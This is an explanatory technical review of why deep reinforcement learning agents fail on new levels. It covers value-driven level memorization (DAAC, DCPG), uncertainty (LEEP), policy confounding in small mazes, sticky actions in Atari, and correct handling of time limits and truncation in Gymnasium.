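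Small differences between published scores deserve caution. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that six report test scores as running averages collected during training, which mix several versions of the policy. The choice of test levels also affects comparisons. When Keshari compared the Heist test scores of two networks on three different draws of levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked significant depended on the draw.

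### Layout, dynamics and appearance in one number

Some large gaps cannot come from background scenery. The partially visible mazes contain only walls, empty cells, the goal and the agent, yet the gap after training on 1,000 of them is 24 points.

A seed can also change how a game behaves. In Procgen's Bossfight, the seed sets the boss's health and the order of its attacks, so an agent that has learned when to dodge on the training levels may mistime its moves on new ones. Some changes in appearance also matter to the task. In Plunder, the seed determines which types of ship are enemies, and a picture in the corner of the screen identifies them. An agent that ignored all changes in appearance would shoot at the wrong ships.

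Low resolution may also reduce agents' scores on new levels. Trumpp and colleagues found that higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot. It also helped a little when agents trained on unlimited levels, where they can't overfit to a fixed set. An agent can therefore score better on new levels because it sees enemies more clearly, even if it relies on the scenery as much as before.

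*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) tested the effects of background and layout separately. Agents were trained on 200 easy levels that all had the same background. One test then used new backgrounds, and another kept the familiar background but used new levels. The scores below are for PPO without augmentation.

| Game | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
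|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 9.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Chaser | 5.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

In Chaser, a game similar to Ms. Pac-Man, new backgrounds lowered the score by about 85 per cent, while new levels lowered it by only about 14 per cent, less than the variation between training runs. In Heist, both changes lowered the score substantially, new levels slightly more. Distorting the colours of training images could double the average score on new backgrounds across seven games, but it lowered the score on new levels.

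The background results probably overstate the problem in ordinary Procgen training, where agents see several backgrounds. They also don't show agents relying on a spurious cue, because a background that never changes during training carries no information about which action to take. More recent benchmarks such as *KAGE-Bench* (2026) change one visual factor at a time, making sensitivity to appearance easier to measure.

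An agent with a gap of zero may still not have learned the intended rule, because new seeds preserve every regularity that the generator builds into all levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every seed. IMPALA agents trained on unlimited levels solved 98 per cent of new ones, but they could have done so by following either rule. Researchers later moved the coin to find out which rule agents had learned.

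## How learning to predict reward ties a policy to individual levels

An agent can choose good actions without knowing how much of a level is left, but it needs that information to predict its reward accurately. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this difference causes part of the performance gap between training levels and new ones. The policy and the value function usually share an encoder, so any detail that improves the value estimate also reaches the policy.

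### Two corridors with different wallpaper

Suppose an agent trains in two corridors that look identical except for their wallpaper. The goal is 5 steps ahead in the green corridor and 20 steps ahead in the blue one, out of sight in both. Reaching it earns a reward of 1. The right action at the start is to walk forward in either corridor, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the values differ:

$$V_{\text{green}} = 0.99^{5} \approx 0.951 \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

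A critic that ignores the wallpaper must give both starting frames the same value. If the agent starts in each corridor equally often, the best single estimate is the average, 0.884, which is off by 0.067 each time. The critic can eliminate this error by using the wallpaper to tell the corridors apart. Gradient descent on the critic's error therefore pushes the encoder to represent the wallpaper, even though the policy does not need it.

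Garcin and colleagues give an identity that makes this cost explicit. With Z for the encoder's output, V for the value and L for the level,

$$I(Z;L) = \big[I(Z;V) - I(Z;V\mid L)\big] + I(Z;L\mid V)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the value information that is specific to levels. Estimating the value of the two starting frames exactly requires one bit, and that bit is redundant once the corridor is known. The encoder therefore has to carry a full bit about which corridor the agent is in.

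Once the shared vector encodes the wallpaper's colour, the policy can use it too. In the one-number version of Song and colleagues' model, a stronger irrelevant input received more weight, so a critic that amplifies the wallpaper signal could lead the policy to rely on it more. The policy might learn a separate route for each colour, then follow the wrong one in a new green corridor with a different layout.

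### Evidence from Procgen games

Raileanu and Fergus found a pair of levels like this in Ninja, a Procgen platform game whose goal is always to the right. The opening scenes are equivalent, but the first level has a black background and the second a blue one. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. Its critic estimates a higher value for the first from the opening frame, although neither level's end is visible. The incentive to learn this difference is weaker than in the corridors, because with the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments and a reward of 10 at the goal, the true values are about 9.76 and 9.51.

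The critic's estimates over a whole episode also suggest memorization. As the agent moved through a Ninja level, the estimate rose almost in a straight line after training on 200 levels, as if it were based on the number of steps remaining, but not after training on 10,000 levels.

In most games, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and also scored better on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus take this as support for a trade-off between accurate value estimates and policies that generalize. This is weak evidence that accurate value estimates hurt generalization, because adding levels makes memorization harder and also teaches the policy more.

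### Separate networks, advantages and frame order

To remedy this, Raileanu and Fergus first give the policy and the value function separate networks, so that the value function's errors no longer change the policy's encoder. They considered this insufficient on its own, citing earlier tests in which agents with separate networks made no visible progress on many games. The policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, and value prediction normally gives the encoder a denser one.

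They replaced that signal with the advantage, which is the extra return from taking a particular action instead of following the current policy. Suppose the policy in the corridors always walks forward. Waiting for one step delays the goal by one step, so the advantage of waiting is

$$0.99^{6} - 0.99^{5} \approx -0.0095 \quad\text{(green)} \qquad 0.99^{21} - 0.99^{20} \approx -0.0082 \quad\text{(blue)}$$

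Walking forward has an advantage of zero in both corridors. The corridors' values differ by 0.133, but the advantages of waiting differ by only 0.0013, about a hundredth as much. The advantage varies mostly with the action, so recognizing the wallpaper hardly improves predictions of it.

The resulting method is decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC). Its policy network maximizes

$$J = J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A_\theta(o_t,a_t) - \hat{A}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

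Here J_π is the usual PPO objective and S is a bonus for varied actions. The last term penalizes errors in the network's advantage prediction A_θ, with a weight α_a of 0.25. The target Â is computed from the rewards received and the separate critic's value estimates. The critic is trained for nine passes over each batch of play and the policy for one.

A further version, IDAAC, tries to remove information about progress through the level from the policy's encoder. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the encoder's vectors for two frames of the same episode and outputs a probability D that the first vector came from the earlier frame. Training the discriminator improves this prediction. Training the encoder minimizes

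$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - D)$$

which is smallest when D is ½, meaning that the vectors no longer reveal the order. The critic has no such penalty. Raileanu and Fergus expect this to help mainly in partly visible games with a goal to reach and levels of varying length. It would be a poor choice where the remaining time should affect the agent's actions.

### Scores on new levels

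With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 on new levels across the 16 Procgen games and IDAAC averaged 163.7. That difference is small compared with the standard deviations of about 6, so the frame-order penalty added little. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), an earlier method with separate networks, scored higher than IDAAC on the training levels (144.5 against 132.2) but lower on new ones (152.2).

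IDAAC's gains varied by game. The new-level score rose from 3.7 to 18.5 in BigFish and from 5.2 to 23.3 in Plunder, but only from 5.9 to 6.8 in Ninja. In Maze the gap between training and new-level scores narrowed, but almost entirely because the training score fell from 9.1 to 6.4. The new-level score stayed at about 5.5.

Two partial versions of DAAC helped isolate the cause. One kept separate networks but trained the policy's encoder to predict values instead of advantages. The other added advantage prediction to an ordinary shared network. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels in most games, which is consistent with the explanation.

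Raileanu and Fergus also replaced the backgrounds of 1,000 recorded frames, using ten new backgrounds for each. In the three games they tested, this changed the encoder's vector less in DAAC and IDAAC than in PPO or PPG, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. The comparison of action probabilities is hard to interpret because some Procgen actions have identical effects, so the test does not establish that the behaviour of DAAC and IDAAC agents depended less on the background.

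### Delayed critics and shared encoders

Sharing an encoder between the policy and the value function does not by itself make generalization worse. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) give a counterexample in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), uses one encoder for both. For 32 rounds of play, it updates the policy while a penalty holds the value estimates in place. It then trains the value function on all 32 rounds together while a penalty holds the policy in place.

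The table gives average scores on new levels, with PPO at 100 in each column. The 2022 column comes from Moon and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | Policy's encoder | 2021 score | 2022 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | Separate, also learns values | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | Separate, also learns advantages | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | As DAAC, with frame order hidden | 163.7 | 129.9 |
| DCPG | Shared, with delayed value learning | – | 184.5 |

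DAAC and IDAAC lost much of their advantage in the rerun. Moon and colleagues report that they could reproduce the original scores only by choosing some settings separately for each game, whereas their comparison used the same settings for every game. They also tried DCPG with a second critic that used its own encoder to supply the advantage estimates. This variant scored 174.4, above PPG but below plain DCPG, so DCPG did not need a fully separate critic.

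Their measurements still support half of the original explanation. They checked whether an update that improves the value estimate for one game state also improves it for another. This happened less as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200, which suggests that the critic was memorizing states. Delayed updates reduced the problem in 12 of the 16 games. Value learning seems to damage a shared encoder mostly when it uses small, recent batches, which the critic can fit by memorizing levels.

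### What the two encoders contain

Garcin and colleagues directly measured how much information PPO's encoders held about which Procgen level the agent was playing. When they separated the actor and critic networks, the actor's vector held 20 per cent less of this information and the critic's held 35 per cent more. Separation also raised scores on both training and new levels. The separated agent outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

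These results fit the idea that the critic needs level-specific detail and the actor does better without it. They fit the rest of the remedy less well, because adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference, and PPO improved with separate networks even without a substitute for the value signal, contrary to the earlier tests that Raileanu and Fergus cited. Part of the improvement may also come from how often each network reused the data, since the shared agent made three passes over each batch, while the separated one made one pass for the actor and nine for the critic.

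PPG is harder to explain this way. Separating its networks increased the share of available level information that the actor's encoder captured, from 70.0 to 75.5 per cent. The share was only 52.3 per cent in separated PPO, yet PPG generalizes better. Garcin and colleagues found that teaching the actor's encoder to predict values helped when the batches were large and varied. They suggest that the actor benefits from any information that holds across levels, including about value.

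Separate actor and critic networks still affect each other through the data. The separate PPO actor's vector held 37 per cent more information about value than the shared network's, although the actor was not trained to predict value. The frames it saw contained more of this information, because the critic's estimates influence which actions the policy learns and so which situations it visits. The actor's encoder was no more efficient at extracting the information.

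*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) gives the critic, but not the actor, information about which of 200 Procgen levels the agent is playing. Two ways of using this information raised normalized returns on unseen levels by 21.2 and 40.8 per cent over a single critic without it. Returns on the training levels also rose in most games, so some of the gain may reflect better learning overall. DAAC is also still used outside image-based games. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts its separate networks and advantage prediction for an agent that selects optimization algorithms, whose expected return depends heavily on how much of its budget remains.

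### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

A policy can also fail on new levels without using any misleading cue. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map earns the most reward. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and looking through the windows is better if map-reading succeeds less than 95 per cent of the time.

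The map shows where the otters are, so a robot that could read it perfectly would have all the information it needs. A robot with limited training does not know which of several readings is correct. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observed task, in which each episode takes place in one of the worlds consistent with the training data and the agent cannot see which one. If the agent's initial assumptions about those worlds are right, its expected score in this imagined task equals its expected score on new levels.

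The best policy for such a task usually needs memory or, without memory, some randomness. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A Q-learning agent trained on 10,000 pictures repeated the same guess for a picture at every step. It loses no points this way on familiar pictures, but if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until the 20-step limit.

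Suppose the evidence leaves an 80 per cent chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 20 per cent chance that it shows a coat. Always answering "shirt" gives an average of 4 wrong guesses, because all 20 guesses are wrong one time in five. Answering "shirt" first and then "coat" gives an average of 0.2. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy without memory does best when it gives each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here that means ⅔ for "shirt" and ⅓ for "coat", which gives an average of 0.8 wrong guesses.

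This may help explain why Keshari's agents did so much worse on new Miner levels when they always took their most probable action. An agent that repeats a failed move can stay stuck indefinitely. But adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues construct tasks in which the best memoryless policy acts randomly only where it is uncertain, and a policy that acts randomly in every state does little better than uniform guessing.

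A practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives substantial probability to any action that is likely under at least one of the four. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO finished with a worse policy than the random one it started from, while LEEP did not.

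An agent's reliance on a spurious cue can result from uncertainty about which input is the real signal. In the one-number model, a learner cannot tell from a single training level which of the two inputs that is. If both possibilities are equally likely, the weights (½, ½) minimize the expected squared error on a new level. These weights are then a sensible hedge for the learner, even though they look like a shortcut to someone who knows the real signal. More varied levels can supply the missing information, but changing the encoder cannot.

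The game-by-game results suggest that neither explanation accounts for every game. In BigFish, IDAAC scored five times as high as PPO, whereas LEEP only matched PPO. In Maze, where LEEP helped, IDAAC barely changed the score on new levels, and its Heist score of 3.5 is close to what Keshari measured for random play.

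## How an agent's own routine makes irrelevant cues predictive

An agent's behaviour alone can lead it to develop a shortcut, even within a single level. As training goes on, the agent settles on one way of doing the task and stops seeing most other situations, so otherwise unrelated features of the task always appear together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. The policy influences both what the agent saw earlier and what it sees now, which creates a correlation between the two that would vanish if the agent behaved differently.

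### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal indicating the correct goal. Reaching that goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the signal until it reaches a goal.

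A trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. After the first move, its location shows which signal it received. The policy can ignore the signal from then on without losing reward, as long as the two paths never share a cell.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that received the green signal ends up on the lower path. In its usual runs, that path always leads to the purple goal, so the agent goes there and loses a point. The goals and rewards are unchanged, and the agent could have walked to the same cell in the original maze. The average return of PPO agents on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once they settled into fixed routes.

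To check the cause, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same history of observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and compared the action probabilities. After 10,000 steps of training, the colour affected these probabilities most at the top right of the maze, where the agents had learned to use the signal near the goals. By 100,000 steps they had lost this ability, and the colour affected only their choice at the start.

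### Sufficient everywhere, or only on the usual route

A representation Φ(s) keeps some variables of the state s and drops the rest. It is Markov if it predicts the reward and the next representation as well as the full state does:

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \qquad P(\Phi(s')\mid s,a) = P(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

These equations must hold for every state s and action a. A representation is π-Markov if they hold for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the location and the original signal. Under the optimal policy, the location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

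While the agent follows its routine, standing on the green goal always brings a reward of +1. If someone intervened and placed the agent there, the reward would be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A representation is confounded by the policy when its predictions differ between these two cases. Suau and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a π-Markov representation uses fewer variables than a minimal Markov one.

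A routine can also make an irrelevant variable sufficient for choosing actions. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of elapsed steps determines its location, so it can choose every action from the step count alone. The timer in Sonic is a cue of this type.

### When the habit forms and what prevents it

Two other mazes show the same failure. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. During training it always starts at the key's end, so being near the door implies having the key. This no longer holds when a test starts the agent near the door without the key. Diversion shows that policy confounding does not require hidden information. The agent sees both its row and its column throughout, but its usual route stays in the top row, so the policy learns to ignore the row and fails when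 a test forces the agent into the bottom row.

PPO failed all three tests, but DQN, the deep Q-learning method that Mnih and colleagues developed for Atari, passed them. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past play, and a buffer of 100,000 steps still contains the varied behaviour of earlier policies. When Suau and colleagues kept only the last 10,000 steps, DQN's score on the icy maze also fell, unless the agent continued to take 10 per cent of its actions at random. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the drop in the T-Maze and Diversion but not in Key2Door.

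Figures from a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why occasional random moves don't solve the problem in Key2Door. In a slightly different version of the task, an agent that moves at random has the key 83 per cent of the time when it stands next to the door. If it takes the best action 80 per cent of the time, that rises to 99.7 per cent. The agent therefore almost never reaches the door without the key, which is the situation that would teach it to check for the key.

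The follow-up proposes a different remedy, based on the advantage. Raileanu and Fergus had used advantages because they reveal little about which level the agent is playing, while Suau is concerned with how much weight rare experiences get. Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location, so it gives standing next to the door a single value, whether or not it has the key. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. For a policy that takes the best action 90 per cent of the time, the average value is about 0.994, so moving right has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. One failure counts about as much as 170 successes. In general,

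$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a\mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

where P is the share of this state and action among all those with the same representation, Q is the action's expected return, and Q̃ is the average return of the others. The more routine the experience, the smaller the first factor.

Training on advantages and training on raw returns give the same update when averaged over unlimited data, but they differ when a batch is too small to include the rare cases. In Suau's experiments, PPO did well in all three altered mazes when trained on advantages and poorly when trained on raw returns.

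PPO had failed earlier even though it normally uses advantages. Most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, and Suau suspected that this removes their benefit. PPO did fail the Key2Door test with rescaling switched on. But the agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes through the T-Maze, so broader experience may explain part of their success. All of this evidence comes from small grids, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

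An agent's routine can also stop it from improving. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) built a maze that the agent sees as pixels. The maze usually sends the agent into an upper corridor and occasionally into a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1. Moving up earns a large bonus in the upper corridor and a far larger penalty in the lower one. As long as the agent always moves right, the two end cells are worth the same, and PPO's encoder gave them the same vector. PPO then could not take the bonus without risking the penalty, and its return stayed at about 4.8. Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm also trains the encoder to predict rewards and future vectors, while discouraging large policy changes. It gave the two cells different vectors and reached a return of about 8.

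Habitual postures may have a similar effect in simulated robots. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) placed trained agents in the middle of other agents' successful runs. PPO agents controlling a humanoid failed 3.9 per cent of the time in their own runs and 81.6 per cent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent tended to hold the humanoid's upper body in its own fixed posture. Suau and colleagues count this as policy confounding, but the agents may simply have lacked practice at recovering from unfamiliar poses. PPO agents controlling a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, failed in only 3.5 per cent of such handovers.

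If either explanation is right, training from more varied starting points should help. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier, which cut the failure rate of soft actor-critic (SAC) to less than a third in most settings. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes starting each episode with a random-length period of exploration and training only on what follows.

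### Memorized button presses and sticky actions

Atari games allow an extreme version of the same habit. The console and its emulator are deterministic by design, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. The same button presses from the same start therefore always produce the same game, so an agent can repeat a good sequence without using the screen.

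In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action. It needs to try each sequence only once because the outcome never changes.

Their countermeasure was to introduce sticky actions, with a repeat probability ς:

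$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here a_t is the action the agent chose and A_t is the one the emulator executes. With ς = 0.25, a script that changes buttons 20 times has a 0.75²⁰ (about 0.3 per cent) chance of running exactly on time. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

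| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by at least 60 per cent in every game and DQN's by at most 11 per cent, so DQN was not relying on a fixed sequence of actions.

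An older safeguard makes the agent wait for a random number of steps, usually up to 30, before play begins. Castro says this is still the default in most implementations. It is weaker because the game stays deterministic after the wait, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with it. Researchers often combine the two safeguards. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses a repeat probability of 0.25 and up to 30 idle steps.

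Sticky actions force the agent to react to the screen, but they don't affect which part of the screen it reacts to. If the agent is already holding "right", repeating the last action changes nothing, so a clock still predicts the character's position almost as well as before. The opponent's paddle in Pong still follows the ball, and a score display still rises with progress. Brief delays also do little to expose the agent to distant parts of a game that its routine avoids.

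### Correlations with a hidden common cause

The T-Maze agent could have broken the link between location and signal by taking another route. Other correlations hold whatever the agent does. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, but both follow the daily cycle of sun and human activity, which the car does not observe. A policy that treats darkness as a sign of an empty road may fail when a special event fills the streets at night. The car cannot learn through exploration that darkness is an unreliable cue, because none of its actions bring heavy traffic out after dark.

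Ding and colleagues therefore construct the missing combinations. Their algorithm takes a recorded state, picks one feature i, and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state k. It chooses the k that maximizes

$$\frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}$$

so the two states differ greatly in feature i and little in everything else. A busy daytime scene can become a busy night-time one. A learned causal model, with a penalty that encourages it to use few inputs, then predicts the next state and reward, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and constructed data.

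The experiments covered eight driving and robot-arm tasks and changed the correlation at test time. A score of 1 equals what ordinary SAC earns when the correlation stays the same.

| Training method | Driving, brightness and traffic | Robot arm, handle and door positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| SAC with random noise added to the state | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| SAC that seeks out uncertain situations | 0.47 | 0.05 |
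| SAC with recombined states | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Random noise shifts each feature slightly around its usual value, which leaves day and heavy traffic linked. Seeking out uncertain situations helped in some of the other tasks, but it can only find combinations that the training environment contains. Recombination swaps features, which can break genuine causal links as well as spurious ones. Performance fell in both the original and the altered tasks when the algorithm modified more than about 80 per cent of the data. Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm only on short lists of state features, and an image does not represent brightness and traffic as separate numbers that can be swapped.

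A designer who knows which features are spurious can avoid the problem by withholding them. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a PPO agent that received only the four relevant features of its state performed almost identically when noise replaced the eight spurious ones. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) instead has the agent learn a causal model from its own experience. In a test with two state variables, that agent ignored the one with no effect on reward. SAC and an agent with an ordinary learned model relied on it, and did worse when the experimenters set its value directly.

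Old data is a remedy for policy confounding, but data from another player can introduce a hidden cause. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent on recorded games of Pong. The demonstrator could see the opponent, but the learner cannot. The opponent's position influenced both where the demonstrator aimed and whether the shot succeeded, so shots to the centre look more effective in the recordings than they are. DQN's replay buffer does not have this problem if the agent saw everything that its earlier actions depended on.

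## Timers and time limits

An agent can legitimately use time as an input when the best action, or the reward still to come, changes with time while the rest of the scene stays the same. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot making tea, which has to lift the infuser once the tea has steeped, even if the cup looks the same throughout. The Sonic agents that relied on the on-screen timer had no such reason to use it, because the right moment to jump depends on where the pit is.

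*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of task that look alike in training because both stop after a fixed number of steps. In time-limited tasks, the deadline is part of the problem, as in a race to cover the most ground in a minute. In time-unlimited tasks, the designers want behaviour that could continue indefinitely, and they split training into episodes only to give the agent more varied experience.

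### When the deadline is part of the task

If an episode really ends at step T, the value of a state s depends on the remaining time T − t as well as on s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target for the value estimate is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here v̂ is the agent's current estimate. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping.

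An agent that does not receive the remaining time cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, a problem Pardo and colleagues call state aliasing. To such an agent, episodes seem to end at random, and the apparent risk of ending in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. With a time limit of T steps, an agent that spends the whole episode in its starting state sees a 1/T chance of the episode ending there, while one that always leaves at once sees no chance.

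The Last Moment problem illustrates the difficulty with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and each further step there loses 1. In a 10-step episode, jumping on the last step earns 1, jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8, and never jumping earns 0. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait nine steps and then jump. An agent that sees only the current state must use the same jump probability at every step in A. Any fixed nonzero probability loses reward on average, so its best policy is never to jump.

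Missing time information can also distort the values themselves. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, reaching the top-right cell earns 50 and reaching the bottom-left cell earns 20. Each move costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.99 and no time input. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, because one move is always enough. From a cell one move further out, the agent may have three, two or one steps left. If these are equally common, two updates in three include the neighbour's value, and the third includes only the cost of the move:

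$$v = \tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99\cdot 49) - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 31.3$$

The true value is about 47.5 with two or more steps left and 0 with one step left, when the agent should not move. The estimate of 31.3 is wrong in both cases, and it makes moving look worthwhile even when too little time remains to reach the goal.

The error also spreads to states farther from the goal. The same formula gives about 19.7 three moves from the goal and 12.0 four moves from it, although no episode is long enough for four moves. The trained agent always headed for the nearest goal, even if it was out of reach. An agent with a separate table of values for each time step learned to stay put when it was too late to reach a goal. The best policy here doesn't need a clock, since "walk if a goal is within three moves, otherwise stay" is enough, but without one the agent learned the wrong values. Methods that learn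 from complete returns instead of bootstrapping don't spread the error this way, though they still can't solve the Last Moment problem without knowing the time.

In other tasks the right action changes during the episode. Pardo and colleagues simulated a car in a slow queue, nine places from an exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so and a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue has not moved, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking immediately. A PPO agent that saw the remaining time learned to adapt to it. Ordinary PPO learned a fixed mixture of the two actions, which varied with the random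 seed.

Pardo and colleagues then compared the two versions of PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. The time-aware version, which also received the remaining time as an input, scored higher on several tasks. With γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO often scored about as well at first and then levelled off, for example on the walking robots Walker2d and Humanoid. As agents improve, they survive until the time limit more often, so they get more conflicting returns from similar-looking situations. With γ = 1, where the conflicts are larger, ordinary PPO often broke down.

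The effect of the time input was most visible in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, a "photo finish" that gained some extra distance. The fall that would follow doesn't reduce the agent's reward because the episode is over. The dive is the right behaviour under this objective, and the agent needs the time input to know when to do it.

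### When the cut-off exists only for training

The same dive would be a failure in a robot meant to keep hopping. For time-unlimited tasks, Pardo and colleagues use a different target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

Partial-episode bootstrapping leaves the remaining time out of the agent's input, because the reward available from a given posture does not depend on when a training episode stops.

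Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and can walk forever. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100 at every step, so the target when the time limit cuts off the episode should be 1 + 0.99·100 = 100. Code that treats the cut-off as a real ending uses a target of 1. Because the robot is in the same posture at the cut-off as in the middle of the episode, its value estimate for that posture settles between 1 and 100.

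In the Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to go for the 50-point goal from every position, which is right if time is unlimited. A Hopper trained with this method on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. With 300-step training episodes, the method clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

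Mishandled cut-offs also interfere with replay buffers, because the frequency of time-outs changes as the agent improves, which makes old experience misleading. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier gridworld experiment in which Q-learning got much worse as its buffer grew, and found that bootstrapping at the time limit almost removed the effect. The large buffers that protected DQN from policy confounding therefore need correctly handled cut-offs.

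The wrong target gives an agent that sees a timer another incentive to use it. Because the targets drop at the cut-off, a critic can reduce its error by reading the timer, and a shared encoder then makes that information available to the policy. Correct targets remove only this incentive. This argument follows from the equations, but the experiments by Pardo and colleagues did not use images.

### "Terminated" and "truncated" in Gymnasium

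Many implementations made this mistake because the most common software encouraged it. OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". Version 0.26 replaced it with two, and Gym's successor, Gymnasium, kept them. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell. "Truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the episode, usually a time limit. The correct target uses only the first:

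$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,\hat v(s')$$

Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the library's documentation, gives the same line with "done" in place of "terminated" as the usual mistake.

If a deadline is part of the task, reaching it counts as termination, and the agent's observation has to include the remaining time. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If finishing terminates the episode, a car can cross the line even when it is about to crash. If finishing truncates the episode, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

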